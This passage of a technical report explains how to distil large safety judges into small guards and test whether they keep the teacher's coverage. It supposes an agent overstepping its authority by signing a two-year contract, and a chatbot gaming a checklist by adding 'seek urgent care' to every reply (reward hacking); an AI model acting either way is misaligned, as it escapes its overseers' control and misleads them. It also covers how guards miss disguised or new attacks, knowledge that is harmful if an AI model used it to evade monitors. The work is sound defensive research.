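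The third requirement concerns the misses that the small model adds to those the large model already makes. As with the delay in a random audit, an operator might accept these added misses for spam but not for instructions on making a weapon, unless another check reviews the reply before the user sees it.

A consistency test should reword the teacher's input as well as repeat it, because a teacher can give the same verdict every time on identical input and still change it when "prohibited" becomes "not allowed". The test should also compare the teacher's verdicts with those of a second teacher from a different model family. The seven safety judges whose votes trained the encoders at PricewaterhouseCoopers would do badly on this comparison. A developer whose teachers disagree can still distil after paying people to label the disputed cases.

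The number of verdicts changed by a policy revision shows how much relabelling it requires, and the break-even volume shows whether the relabelling is worth doing. Le and colleagues also recommend numbering every version of the policy. Otherwise a change in the rules can look like a change in the system's quality.

The number of positives needed is hard to predict. Paramasivam and Rajkumar used at most 25 examples per criterion from public sources, while LinkedIn used 312,000 examples in total and rebalanced them so that low grades were about as common as high ones. Positives can also be hard to find, since a random sample of traffic contains few.

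A learning curve gives a better answer than a fixed number. In the study of science rubrics, the probe's macro-F1 rose as follows:

| Training questions | 50 | 100 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1 | 0.767 | 0.805 | 0.818 | 0.828 | 0.834 |

The first doubling of the labelled questions raised the score by 0.038 and the last by only 0.006, so labelling another thousand questions of the same kind would probably help very little. A learning curve that levels off near the rate at which people agree with each other suggests that the task suits the student. If it levels off much lower, the cause may be missing evidence, an unclear policy or a student that is too small. If it is still rising, the developer needs more labels. A level curve doesn't show how the student will do on new material, since the same kind of probe scored much lower on answers from other models.

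### Detecting a refusal: distil

Developers who test whether a model turns down harmful requests need a judge to sort thousands of replies into refusals and compliance. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) defines these categories precisely. A reply counts as compliance if it gives substantial content that directly helps with the request, and as a refusal otherwise, whether it starts with an apology or with "Sure".

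The researchers labelled 7,040 replies to 440 unsafe requests by hand and used 2,640 of them to fine-tune judges. Half of the replies answered requests that the researchers had reworded, translated or encoded. These were harder to judge, because a model might simply repeat a translated request, or write a list that looked helpful but wasn't. The table shows how well some of the judges agreed with people on the remaining replies, and how long each took to judge 440 replies:

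| Judge | Kappa | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.789 | 260 s |
| GPT-4o, reasoning step by step | 0.749 | 1,200 s |
| Mistral 7B | 0.539 | 18 s |
| Mistral 7B, fine-tuned | 0.810 | 11 s |
| BERT (small encoder), fine-tuned | 0.746 | 4 s |
| WildGuard | 0.606 | 13 s |
| Llama Guard 2 8B | 0.390 | 13 s |
| Keyword matching | 0.373 | about 0 s |

A kappa of 0.81 means the judge and the people agreed on about 92% of replies, if the judge found compliance about as often as they did. The encoder agreed with the people on about 89%, which may be good enough for routine testing. Llama Guard 2 did badly, probably because its designers built it to recognise harmful content, and a refusal can discuss a harmful subject at length.

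Judging whether a reply complied with a request is narrow enough to distil. The request and the reply contain the evidence the judge needs. Fine-tuned judges agree closely with people, although a developer should still measure how well people agree with one another. When the judge works offline, a mistake slightly distorts a test result but doesn't let anything harmful through. The definition of compliance can stay the same when a company changes which requests its models should refuse. About 30% of the labelled replies complied, so there are plenty of positive examples.

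The small judges in this study learned from people's labels, so strictly speaking they aren't distilled. GPT-4o agreed with people nearly as well as the fine-tuned judges did, which suggests its labels could have replaced many of the human ones. The developer would have to prompt GPT-4o carefully, because asking it to reason step by step made it worse.

The training and test replies came from the same 440 requests, so the scores may be somewhat lower on new requests. New models may also refuse in new ways, for instance by answering a harmless part of the question and ignoring the rest without saying so. A developer should label a fresh sample by hand whenever a new model comes out.

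### Flagging harmful medical advice: split the question

"Is this medical advice harmful?" is too broad to distil as a single question, because two doctors may disagree about the answer and it can depend on a patient's age, pregnancy or other medicines. The Quickium researchers thought their own category of harmful advice was poorly defined, and all their models did badly on it.

Some narrower questions are much more promising:

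| Question | What settles it | Who should check it |
|---|---|---|
| Does the reply recommend more than the maximum dose of a medicine? | The reply and a published table of doses | A small model to find the dose, and ordinary software to compare it |
| Does the reply tell someone to stop taking a prescribed medicine? | The reply | A small model |
| Did the user mention an emergency symptom, and did the reply fail to recommend urgent care? | The conversation and a list of symptoms | A small model, if it passes a test |
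| Is the advice safe given everything the user has said? | The whole conversation and medical knowledge | A large model |
| Does the reply sound more certain than the evidence allows? | Medical knowledge | A large model or a doctor |

The dose table serves the same purpose as the official answer in Lin's study, and the list of symptoms partly serves that purpose. The last two questions have nothing similar.

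RubriX's results on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physicians' labels, partly support this split. Paramasivam and Rajkumar measured how closely each judge's ranking of replies matched the physicians', where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. RubriX, the specialised judge, came close to Jev, the general one, on the more concrete question of emergency referrals (0.43 against 0.49). It fell far behind on the vaguer question of whether a reply expressed the right amount of uncertainty (0.15 against 0.48). Neither judge did well enough on emergencies to work alone, so an operator would need to train and test a small model for that check.

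Having a model write the criteria may not be enough either. On HealthBench, EvoLM's rubrics agreed with physicians' rubrics about which of two replies was better 58.4% of the time, compared with about half for guessing. Having physicians write the criteria would be safer.

Splitting a question into a checklist may leave out some kinds of harm, and tests of the small model on the checklist won't reveal this. If the checklist covers 80% of harmful replies and the small model catches 90% of those, its recall on all harmful replies is only 72%. To measure the gap before training, doctors can mark harmful replies without seeing the checklist, then count how many break at least one of its rules.

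Some harms come from combining things that are each acceptable alone. A reply might recommend the maximum daily dose of paracetamol and later suggest a cold remedy at its normal dose. Both would pass a check that looks at each dose separately, but many cold remedies contain paracetamol, so the person could take too much. Le and colleagues accepted a similar limitation at LinkedIn. They score a job's title, seniority and location separately, which makes a grade easy to explain but limits the judge's ability to make loose matches that depend on context.

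Adding checks also increases false alarms. Three checks that each wrongly flag 2% of harmless replies will together flag nearly 6% of them if their mistakes are independent. And if a developer trains a chatbot to pass the checklist, the chatbot may learn to satisfy the wording without serving its purpose, which Shan and Shao call linguistic reward hacking. For example, it could pass the emergency check by adding "seek urgent care" to every reply, even those about minor problems such as blisters.

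A large model should review replies that pass every check but still give someone advice about their own treatment. If a service sends a million replies a day and 6,000 fit this description, reviewing them at $0.002 each would cost $12 a day. If the large model keeps finding the same kind of harm, such as doubled ingredients, doctors can write a new criterion for it and collect examples. The small model can then take over checking for that harm.

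### Judging an agent's unprecedented action: keep the large model

Suppose a company asks an AI agent to keep its website running over a holiday weekend. The site slows down, and the agent signs a two-year contract with a hosting firm to get more capacity. Nobody had told the agent whether it could sign contracts. The company wants to know whether the agent exceeded its authority.

Managers who read the whole record might well agree on the answer, but the record would have to include the company's purchasing rules and perhaps emails approving similar spending. The operator can add those documents to the input, but then the model has to work out which of them apply, and they will be different at the next company. If the model misses a case, the company could be committed to two years of payments before anyone notices.

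Of the criteria that an operator can usually trade off against each other, the supply of positive examples causes the most trouble. If the task is to detect a kind of action that has never happened before, the operator has no real examples to train on and can't plot a learning curve. Spending more on labels won't help until someone knows what to label, and synthetic examples only cover actions that someone has already imagined.

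The operator should therefore keep a large model for this judgment and give it the instructions, the rules and the full record. The large model may still judge badly. GPT-5.5 often misapplied long policies with exceptions, and the large judges that reviewed agents' runs either missed many failures or flagged many good runs. The agent should ask a person before taking an action that is hard to undo.

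Even here, the operator can separate out some narrow questions. Ordinary software can enforce an explicit limit, such as a $100 cap on refunds. A small model can screen for steps such as signing an agreement or spending money, as it could for the emailed contract. If the company later adopts a clear rule about contracts and collects a few hundred labelled cases, the question "Did the agent sign a contract without the required approval?" may become narrow enough to distil. The operator will still need the large model for actions nobody has anticipated.

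## How to test whether a distilled guard keeps the teacher's coverage

Even if a question is narrow enough to distil and the student scores well on a held-out test, the score doesn't show which harmful cases the teacher catches but the student misses. To find these cases, the developer can compare the two models case by case within each kind of harm, and keep comparing them after release. The steps below draw on methods for testing hate-speech filters, code models and compressed language models, but they aren't an established standard for guards.

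A hypothetical online marketplace uses a large model to check private messages between buyers and sellers, and wants a small student to do this instead. All the figures in this example are also hypothetical.

### List what the student has to cover

The marketplace starts by listing the ways in which harmful messages differ from one another:

| Dimension | Values |
|---|---|
| Harm type | Payment fraud, threats, forged prescriptions, stolen goods, hate, sexual harassment |
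| Format | Single message, long conversation, pasted email or document |
| Language | English, Spanish, a mixture of both |
| Directness | Stated openly, hinted at in slang, disguised with odd spelling or split across messages |

A student can do well on every value in the table and still fail on a combination, such as hinted threats in Spanish. There are 162 combinations, so collecting 300 messages for each would take 48,600 harmful messages. Testing each value separately takes far fewer, because every message counts towards a harm type, a format, a language and a level of directness. If the marketplace collects 500 messages for each harm type and balances them across the other three attributes, it has 3,000 in total and 1,000 for each format, language and level of directness. Each combination then has about 19 messages, which is enough to notice if the student fails there completely but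 not to measure a modest loss. The marketplace can collect more for the few combinations where a miss would do the most damage.

*Poly-Guard* (2025) found large differences in guard performance between risk categories, so reporting results by category matters. It also found that attacks got past guards more often in the less severe categories than in the most severe ones.

Translating an English test isn't enough to cover another language. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), a set of hate-speech tests in ten languages, leaves out the English tests on reclaimed slurs and on slurs with a harmless second meaning, because most of the other languages have no direct equivalent. Speakers of the language need to write some of the cases, including some with slang that English doesn't have.

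### Build a reference set that the teacher didn't label

People should label the reference set without seeing either model's verdict. If the teacher supplied the labels, the student would be marked wrong for flagging a harmful message that the teacher had missed. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues avoided this by using test labels that didn't come from their teacher model.

User reports, moderators' past decisions and attempts to evade the guard are better sources of harmful test messages than the teacher's flags. If the marketplace takes them all from the flags, the test will contain none of the harmful messages the teacher missed, and the teacher will have perfect recall.

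A test can be too easy if it reuses the training categories, because a guard can do well just by memorising its training labels. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes an evaluation with 90 harm categories that differ in name and scope from the training categories. Each category also closely resembles at least one other, so the guard has to identify the specific kind of harm, not just detect that harm is present.

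The test set needs two kinds of harmless messages. A random sample of ordinary messages shows how often each model raises a false alarm in normal use. Harmless messages that resemble violations show whether a model reacts to words and ignores their meaning. For this marketplace, they might include "I'd kill for that lamp" and a question about prescription sunglasses.

All versions of a message should be kept together in either the training data or the test data, as Jeon and colleagues did with their prompts. Otherwise the student can pass the test by recognising a message it saw in training. Software can find exact copies and many near-copies but may miss paraphrases and translations, so the team should record which original each version came from.

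### Compare the two models case by case

A student can catch more harmful messages by flagging more of everything. To compare the student and teacher fairly, the marketplace sets both thresholds so that each model flags the same share of ordinary harmless messages, say 1%. It needs many harmless messages to do this accurately. If a model flags 10 out of 1,000, its true false-positive rate could be from about 0.5% to 1.8%. If it flags 100 out of 10,000, the range narrows to 0.8% to 1.2%. When the teacher is a closed model that gives only a verdict, the marketplace can instead measure its false-positive rate and set the student's threshold to match.

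A test on ordinary messages alone can miss differences in how often guards flag harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compares guards at thresholds that each gave a 1% false-positive rate on ordinary chatbot conversations. The original Qwen3Guard flagged 0.4% of the harmless look-alikes, but four fine-tuned versions flagged between 4.8% and 13.7%. Fine-tuning had apparently made the guard more sensitive to alarming words.

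With the thresholds set, the team sorts the harmful messages into four groups:

| | Student catches it | Student misses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher catches it** | Caught by both | Lost |
| **Teacher misses it** | Gained | Missed by both |

Retention is the share of the teacher's correct catches that the student also makes. For category $c$,

$$R_c = \frac{\text{caught by both}_c}{\text{caught by both}_c + \text{lost}_c}$$

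The marketplace found plenty of fraud, but only 200 threats and 50 messages about forged prescriptions. Its results for these three categories are as follows:

| Category | Harmful messages | Caught by both | Lost | Gained | Missed by both | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud | 500 | 388 | 12 | 15 | 85 | 97.0% |
| Threats | 200 | 135 | 25 | 25 | 15 | 84.4% |
| Forged prescriptions | 50 | 39 | 1 | 0 | 10 | 97.5% |

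Overall agreement between the student and the teacher would hide most of the lost coverage of rare harms. Suppose a test set of 10,000 cases includes 20 cases of a rare harm, and the teacher catches all of them. If the student misses all 20 but agrees with the teacher on everything else, their agreement is 99.8%, even though the student has kept none of the teacher's coverage of that harm.

Comparing recall isn't enough either. The teacher and the student each catch 160 of the 200 threats, but not the same 160. The student might miss veiled threats from violent former partners that the teacher caught, and catch crude insults that the teacher missed.

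Compressed models often show this pattern. Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found that some answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so accuracy barely moves. They called these changes flips. (*How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, a 2026 paper, lists some related terms, including "churn" and "negative flips".)

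*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined 1,707 published evaluations and found 145 in which the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original. In half of those, one model was right and the other wrong on more than 7% of items. In the most extreme case, a test with 198 questions, 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right, though equal numbers are more likely to occur by chance in such a small test. McNemar's test, a standard way to compare losses with gains, found no difference because there were as many gains as losses. The marketplace can use that test to learn whether the student is better or worse overall, but it needs to measure retention to learn what the student has lost.

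Some losses may be due to chance. If the teacher changes a few verdicts between runs, even an exact copy would appear to lose some of its catches. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), a study of compressed encoders, measured this variation by rerunning the uncompressed model with different batch sizes and row orders. The marketplace can run the teacher twice and count how many catches from the first run recur in the second.

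The team should then read all the lost messages. People labelled these messages as harmful, so each one is a real miss unless its label is wrong. If 18 of the 25 lost threats never name a weapon or an injury, the team knows to add more examples of that kind. Copying the teacher more closely won't help with the messages that both models missed.

### How many cases the test needs

Retention for forged prescriptions looks slightly better than for payment fraud, but the team has much less evidence for it. To see how much worse the true loss rate could be, the team can calculate a 95% upper bound. If the student lost $k$ of the teacher's $n$ catches, the bound is the value of $p$ that solves

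$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}\,p^i(1-p)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

If the true loss rate were higher than this, the team would see so few losses less than 5% of the time.

With no losses, the equation becomes $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the upper bound is about $3/n$. The team therefore needs about 300 of the teacher's catches, with none lost, to rule out a loss rate above 1%. For payment fraud, the student lost 12 of 400 catches, or 3%, and the upper bound is just under 5%. For forged prescriptions, it lost 1 of 40, or 2.5%, but the upper bound is about 11%.

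Before it sees any results, the team needs to decide how large a loss of coverage it can accept. Medical researchers do this when they test whether a cheaper drug is at most a fixed amount, called the non-inferiority margin, worse than the existing one. If the team chose its margin afterwards, it would be tempted to pick one just above the bound, such as 5% when the bound is 4.8%.

A margin is easier to choose as a number of missed messages. If the teacher catches 8,000 fraudulent messages a month, a 5% margin allows up to 400 extra misses. The marketplace might accept that for fraud, where customers can often get their money back, but set a 1% margin for threats.

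The table shows how many of the teacher's catches a category needs to meet each margin:

| Margin | No losses | One loss | Two losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

These are minimum sizes, and a test this small often rejects a good student. Suppose a student really loses 2% of the teacher's catches. In a sample of 59, it has about a 70% chance of losing at least one, which is enough to fail the 5% margin. In a sample of 400, it can lose up to 12 and still pass, so its chance of passing is about 94%.

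The calculation assumes the messages are independent. Thirty rewordings of each of ten threats make 300 messages, but they provide little more evidence than the ten originals. Testing many categories also makes lucky passes more likely. If a student's true loss rate is just over the margin in 20 categories, it will pass in one of them on average. The team can retest narrow passes on new messages.

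### Withhold something from the training data

So far, the test covers harms that were in the student's training data. To estimate how the student would handle something new, the marketplace can train an extra student without one category, such as forged prescriptions, and test it on that category. It can do the same with a format or a language. The team has to search the remaining training data for examples of what it left out, because requests to forge a prescription may also appear under fraud.

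Ordinary held-out tests can greatly overstate how well a classifier handles new material. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) studies classifiers that detect malicious prompts. One, a probe on a Llama model, had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same datasets. Its AUROC fell to 0.912 when the researchers tested it on whole datasets withheld from training. The chance that it would rank a random malicious prompt below a random harmless one rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

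Withholding a risk category from training doesn't always do much damage. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (2026) describes a small guard trained without four randomly chosen risk topics. The only notable drop was on copyright violations, where accuracy fell to 62.2%. The paper calls this reasonable for a topic absent from training, but the guard still missed more than a third of those prompts. Copyright requests may be harder to catch because they often lack the alarming language found in other harmful requests.

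A guard that takes a list of categories as input needs another test. *ProGuard* (2025) removed half the categories from the list and found that most guards struggled to tell when an unsafe example didn't fit any of the remaining ones.

The marketplace can also train a student on older messages and test it on the latest months. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) did this with ten months of jailbreaks. Without retraining, a detector's recall at a false-positive rate of 0.1% fell from 99.8% to 94.5%, so the share of attacks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

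A drop in the student's recall on new messages is hard to interpret without comparing it with the teacher's. Suppose the teacher's recall drops from 90% on old messages to 84% on new ones, while the student's drops from 88% to 70%. About 6 points of the student's 18-point drop probably reflect harder messages, since the teacher also lost 6, and the other 12 probably reflect a weakness of the student. If both had dropped by 18 points, keeping the large model would not have prevented the drop.

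This comparison can favour the teacher, because the marketplace can remove forged prescriptions from the student's training data, but the teacher's own training data may have included information about them. The teacher would probably do worse on an entirely new threat than the test suggests. Messages written after the teacher's training ended make a fairer test.

A student's performance doesn't necessarily decline faster than its teacher's. *Unknown-Traffic Detection, Calibration and Shortcut Reliance in Distilled Encrypted-Traffic Classifiers* (2026) compared students with a teacher over a year of network traffic. The gap between them narrowed very slightly, though the researchers had expected it to widen. Distillation didn't help the students recognise unknown kinds of traffic, since a student trained without a teacher did as well once the researchers had adjusted its confidence. Network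 traffic is very different from language, so this is only weak evidence about guards.

### Change a few words and check the verdict

A minimal pair is two texts that differ by a few words but need different verdicts. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) used such pairs, like "I hate immigrants" and "I love immigrants", to test hate-speech filters. They reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate, then wrote 29 tests with 3,728 cases. Eighteen contain hate, and the other eleven contain harmless statements that resemble it.

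They tested two BERT encoders, which they had fine-tuned on different datasets, and two commercial filters. The table shows the percentage each got right:

| Test | First BERT | Second BERT | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless cases | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |
| Harmless statements that negate a hateful one ("No Muslim deserves to die") | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
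| Quoting hate in order to condemn it | 26.6 | 32.9 | 15.6 | 79.8 |
| Hate with spaces between letters | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |

SiftNinja did best on the harmless negations because it flagged very little of anything, and it caught only 9% of the hate, so the test needs both the hateful and the harmless half of each pair. The BERT models had macro-F1 scores of about 0.7 on ordinary held-out data, and those scores did not show that the models would flag nearly nine in ten of these harmless negations.

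HateCheck also found that accuracy varied with the group a message targets. The first BERT model was right on 34.9% of the cases about women and on 69% to 74% of the same sentences about the other six groups. These results date from 2020 and 2021, and today's filters may do better, but small encoders of this kind are still commonly used as students. Röttger and colleagues warn that a good result shows only that a model lacks one particular weakness.

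*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to chatbots that refuse harmless requests. It has 250 safe prompts in ten types and 200 unsafe counterparts. For example, "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". Llama 2, with its original instructions, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts. It refused 24 of the 25 prompts that place violent or criminal words in a safe setting, such as a video game.

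GPT-4 fully refused only 6.4% of the safe prompts, but most of those refusals were on prompts about the privacy of fictional characters, where it refused 52%. A low average can therefore hide a high rate of false alarms on one type of prompt, just as it can hide a high rate of misses. These prompts are a good source of safe prompts that look unsafe for testing a guard, but with only 25 per type, a guard that raises no false alarms on a type could still have a true false-alarm rate of up to 11%.

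A metamorphic test alters a text without changing its meaning and checks that the verdict stays the same, unlike a minimal pair, where the meaning changes and the verdict should too. *MTTM* (2023) describes eleven such alterations for text filters, at the level of characters, words and sentences. The researchers first studied messages from real users and found that people had deliberately disguised 121 of 1,476 toxic sentences. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025) applies the same method to audio, with alterations such as shifting the pitch or adding noise. On five commercial filters, the highest error rates ranged from 16.7% to 51.1%.

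For a distilled guard, the team should run the teacher on the altered messages too. If the teacher still catches 95% of the disguised fraud but the student catches only 76%, the student needs disguised examples in its training. If both catch 76%, distillation isn't the cause of the missed fraud.

Wang cites one study that compares students directly with their teachers, *A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code* (Awal, Rochan and Roy, 2025). They distilled two code models with three methods. Their framework, MetaCompress, gives teacher and student the same input and checks whether their labels and confident verdicts match, and whether their probabilities and their accuracy at each level of confidence are similar.

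The students' accuracy at predicting security flaws was within about 3 points of their teachers', but their labels differed from the teachers' on 29% to 36% of cases. The teachers were right only about 61% of the time, and two models with that accuracy and unrelated errors would disagree on about 48% of cases, which makes the disagreement less surprising. On an easier task, finding duplicate code, the teachers were right about 97% of the time and the labels differed on 3% to 7% of cases.

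The largest discrepancy was in confidence. In 62% of the cases where the teacher was at least 90% confident, one student either gave a different label or was less than 90% confident. Some of those labels may still have matched the teacher's. Lower confidence would still matter in a cascade, where the student's confidence determines which cases the large model reviews.

Awal and colleagues also attacked the models by renaming variables, which doesn't change what the code does. In the worst case, the student's performance fell by 285% more than the teacher's, although students sometimes lost less performance than their teachers. These differences did not show up in accuracy on unaltered code.

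### Keep the teacher running on a sample

After release, the marketplace can keep running the teacher on a sample of messages and have people check the cases where the teacher and student disagree. As in the earlier audit example, a random sample finds few misses. If there are 100 misses among 10 million messages that the student passed, a random sample of 10,000 will contain 0.1 of them on average. The marketplace would need to sample about 300,000 messages for a 95% chance of including at least one.

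Sampling by score finds more misses with the same number of checks. Suppose the 1% of passed messages with the highest harm scores, 100,000 in all, contain 60 of the 100 misses. The marketplace could spend its 10,000 checks like this:

| Messages passed by the student | Number | Misses among them | Sample | Misses expected in the sample | Messages each check represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
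| Highest-scoring 1% | 100,000 | 60 | 8,000 | 4.8 | 12.5 |
| The rest | 9,900,000 | 40 | 2,000 | 0.008 | 4,950 |

The last column gives the weights for estimating the total. If $N_g$ is the number of messages in a group, $n_g$ the number in the sample and $m_g$ the number of misses found, then

$$\text{estimated misses} = \sum_g \frac{N_g}{n_g}\, m_g$$

If the team finds five misses in the high-scoring group and none in the rest, it estimates about 63 misses. Without the weights, it would scale 5 misses in 10,000 checks up to 5,000 in 10 million.

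The estimate of 63 is too low because the sample found none of the 40 misses with low scores. Finding no misses in 2,000 random checks is compatible with up to about 15,000 misses in that group. This uncertainty is the reason to keep checking a random share and pool the results over time. If 150 rounds of 2,000 checks found no misses and the traffic hadn't changed, the upper bound would fall to about 100.

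The marketplace can also run a second small guard of a different kind, such as a word-count classifier, on every message and check more of the messages where the two guards disagree. These messages form a third group with its own weight. Disagreement can reveal some of the student's confident mistakes, but not those that both guards make.

### When to retrain or return a category to the large model

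Like the margins, the conditions for acting should be in place before release, when nobody yet has a reason to explain away a bad result. The marketplace might choose these:

| What happens | What the marketplace does |
|---|---|
| The upper bound on losses in a category exceeds its margin | Returns the category to the large model until a retrained student passes |
| The random sample contains several similar misses | Sends that topic to the large model, collects examples and retrains |
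| Disagreement with the teacher doubles from its level at release | Checks whether the traffic or the teacher has changed, and retrains if the traffic has |
| False alarms on ordinary messages rise above 1% | Adjusts the threshold and measures retention again |
| The service adds a language, a format or a rule | Keeps the large model for it until the student passes a test there |

As in any cascade, handing a harm category back to the large model works only if the student still forwards the relevant messages. Otherwise, the large model has to read every message in which the harm could appear.

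Retraining needs new labels. *JailbreaksOverTime* got its best results with human labels, which are expensive. Training the detector on its own predictions also worked, as long as it started with enough training data and was retrained often enough to keep up with gradual changes. A detector is unlikely to learn about a harm it doesn't recognise from its own predictions, so the marketplace should include the misses that people confirmed in the audits in the retraining data.

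### A loss statement for the marketplace's guard

Wang proposes that anyone who releases a distilled model should publish a Distillation Loss Statement, which names what the student lost and explains why the remaining losses are acceptable. Wang sets no numerical limits, because an acceptable loss depends on how people will use the model. For the marketplace's student, the statement might look like this:

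| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Deployment context | Checks private messages in English and Spanish and blocks harmful ones before delivery |
| Primary metric | Recall on payment fraud, with a 1% false-positive rate: 80.6%, against 80.0% for the teacher |
| Other critical abilities | Catching threats and forged prescriptions, understanding hints, leaving look-alikes alone |
| Preservation targets | At most 5% of the teacher's catches lost for fraud and forged prescriptions, and 1% for threats |
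| Stress tests | Minimal pairs, disguised spelling, the latest three months, one student trained without forged prescriptions |
| Observed or unmeasured losses | Fraud: 12 of 400 lost, upper bound 4.8%. Threats: 25 of 160 lost, upper bound about 21%. Forged prescriptions: 1 of 40 lost, upper bound about 11%. Voice messages: not tested |
| Accepted losses and intended differences | The fraud losses, because customers can claim refunds. The student also flags fewer jokes between friends than the teacher, which the marketplace wanted |
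| What follows for use | The student decides fraud cases alone. The large model reviews every hostile message and every message that mentions medicine. The student doesn't check voice messages |

Anyone reading only the second row would conclude the student was slightly better than its teacher. The marketplace would need a new statement after each retraining, because a new student may miss different messages even if its scores stay the same.
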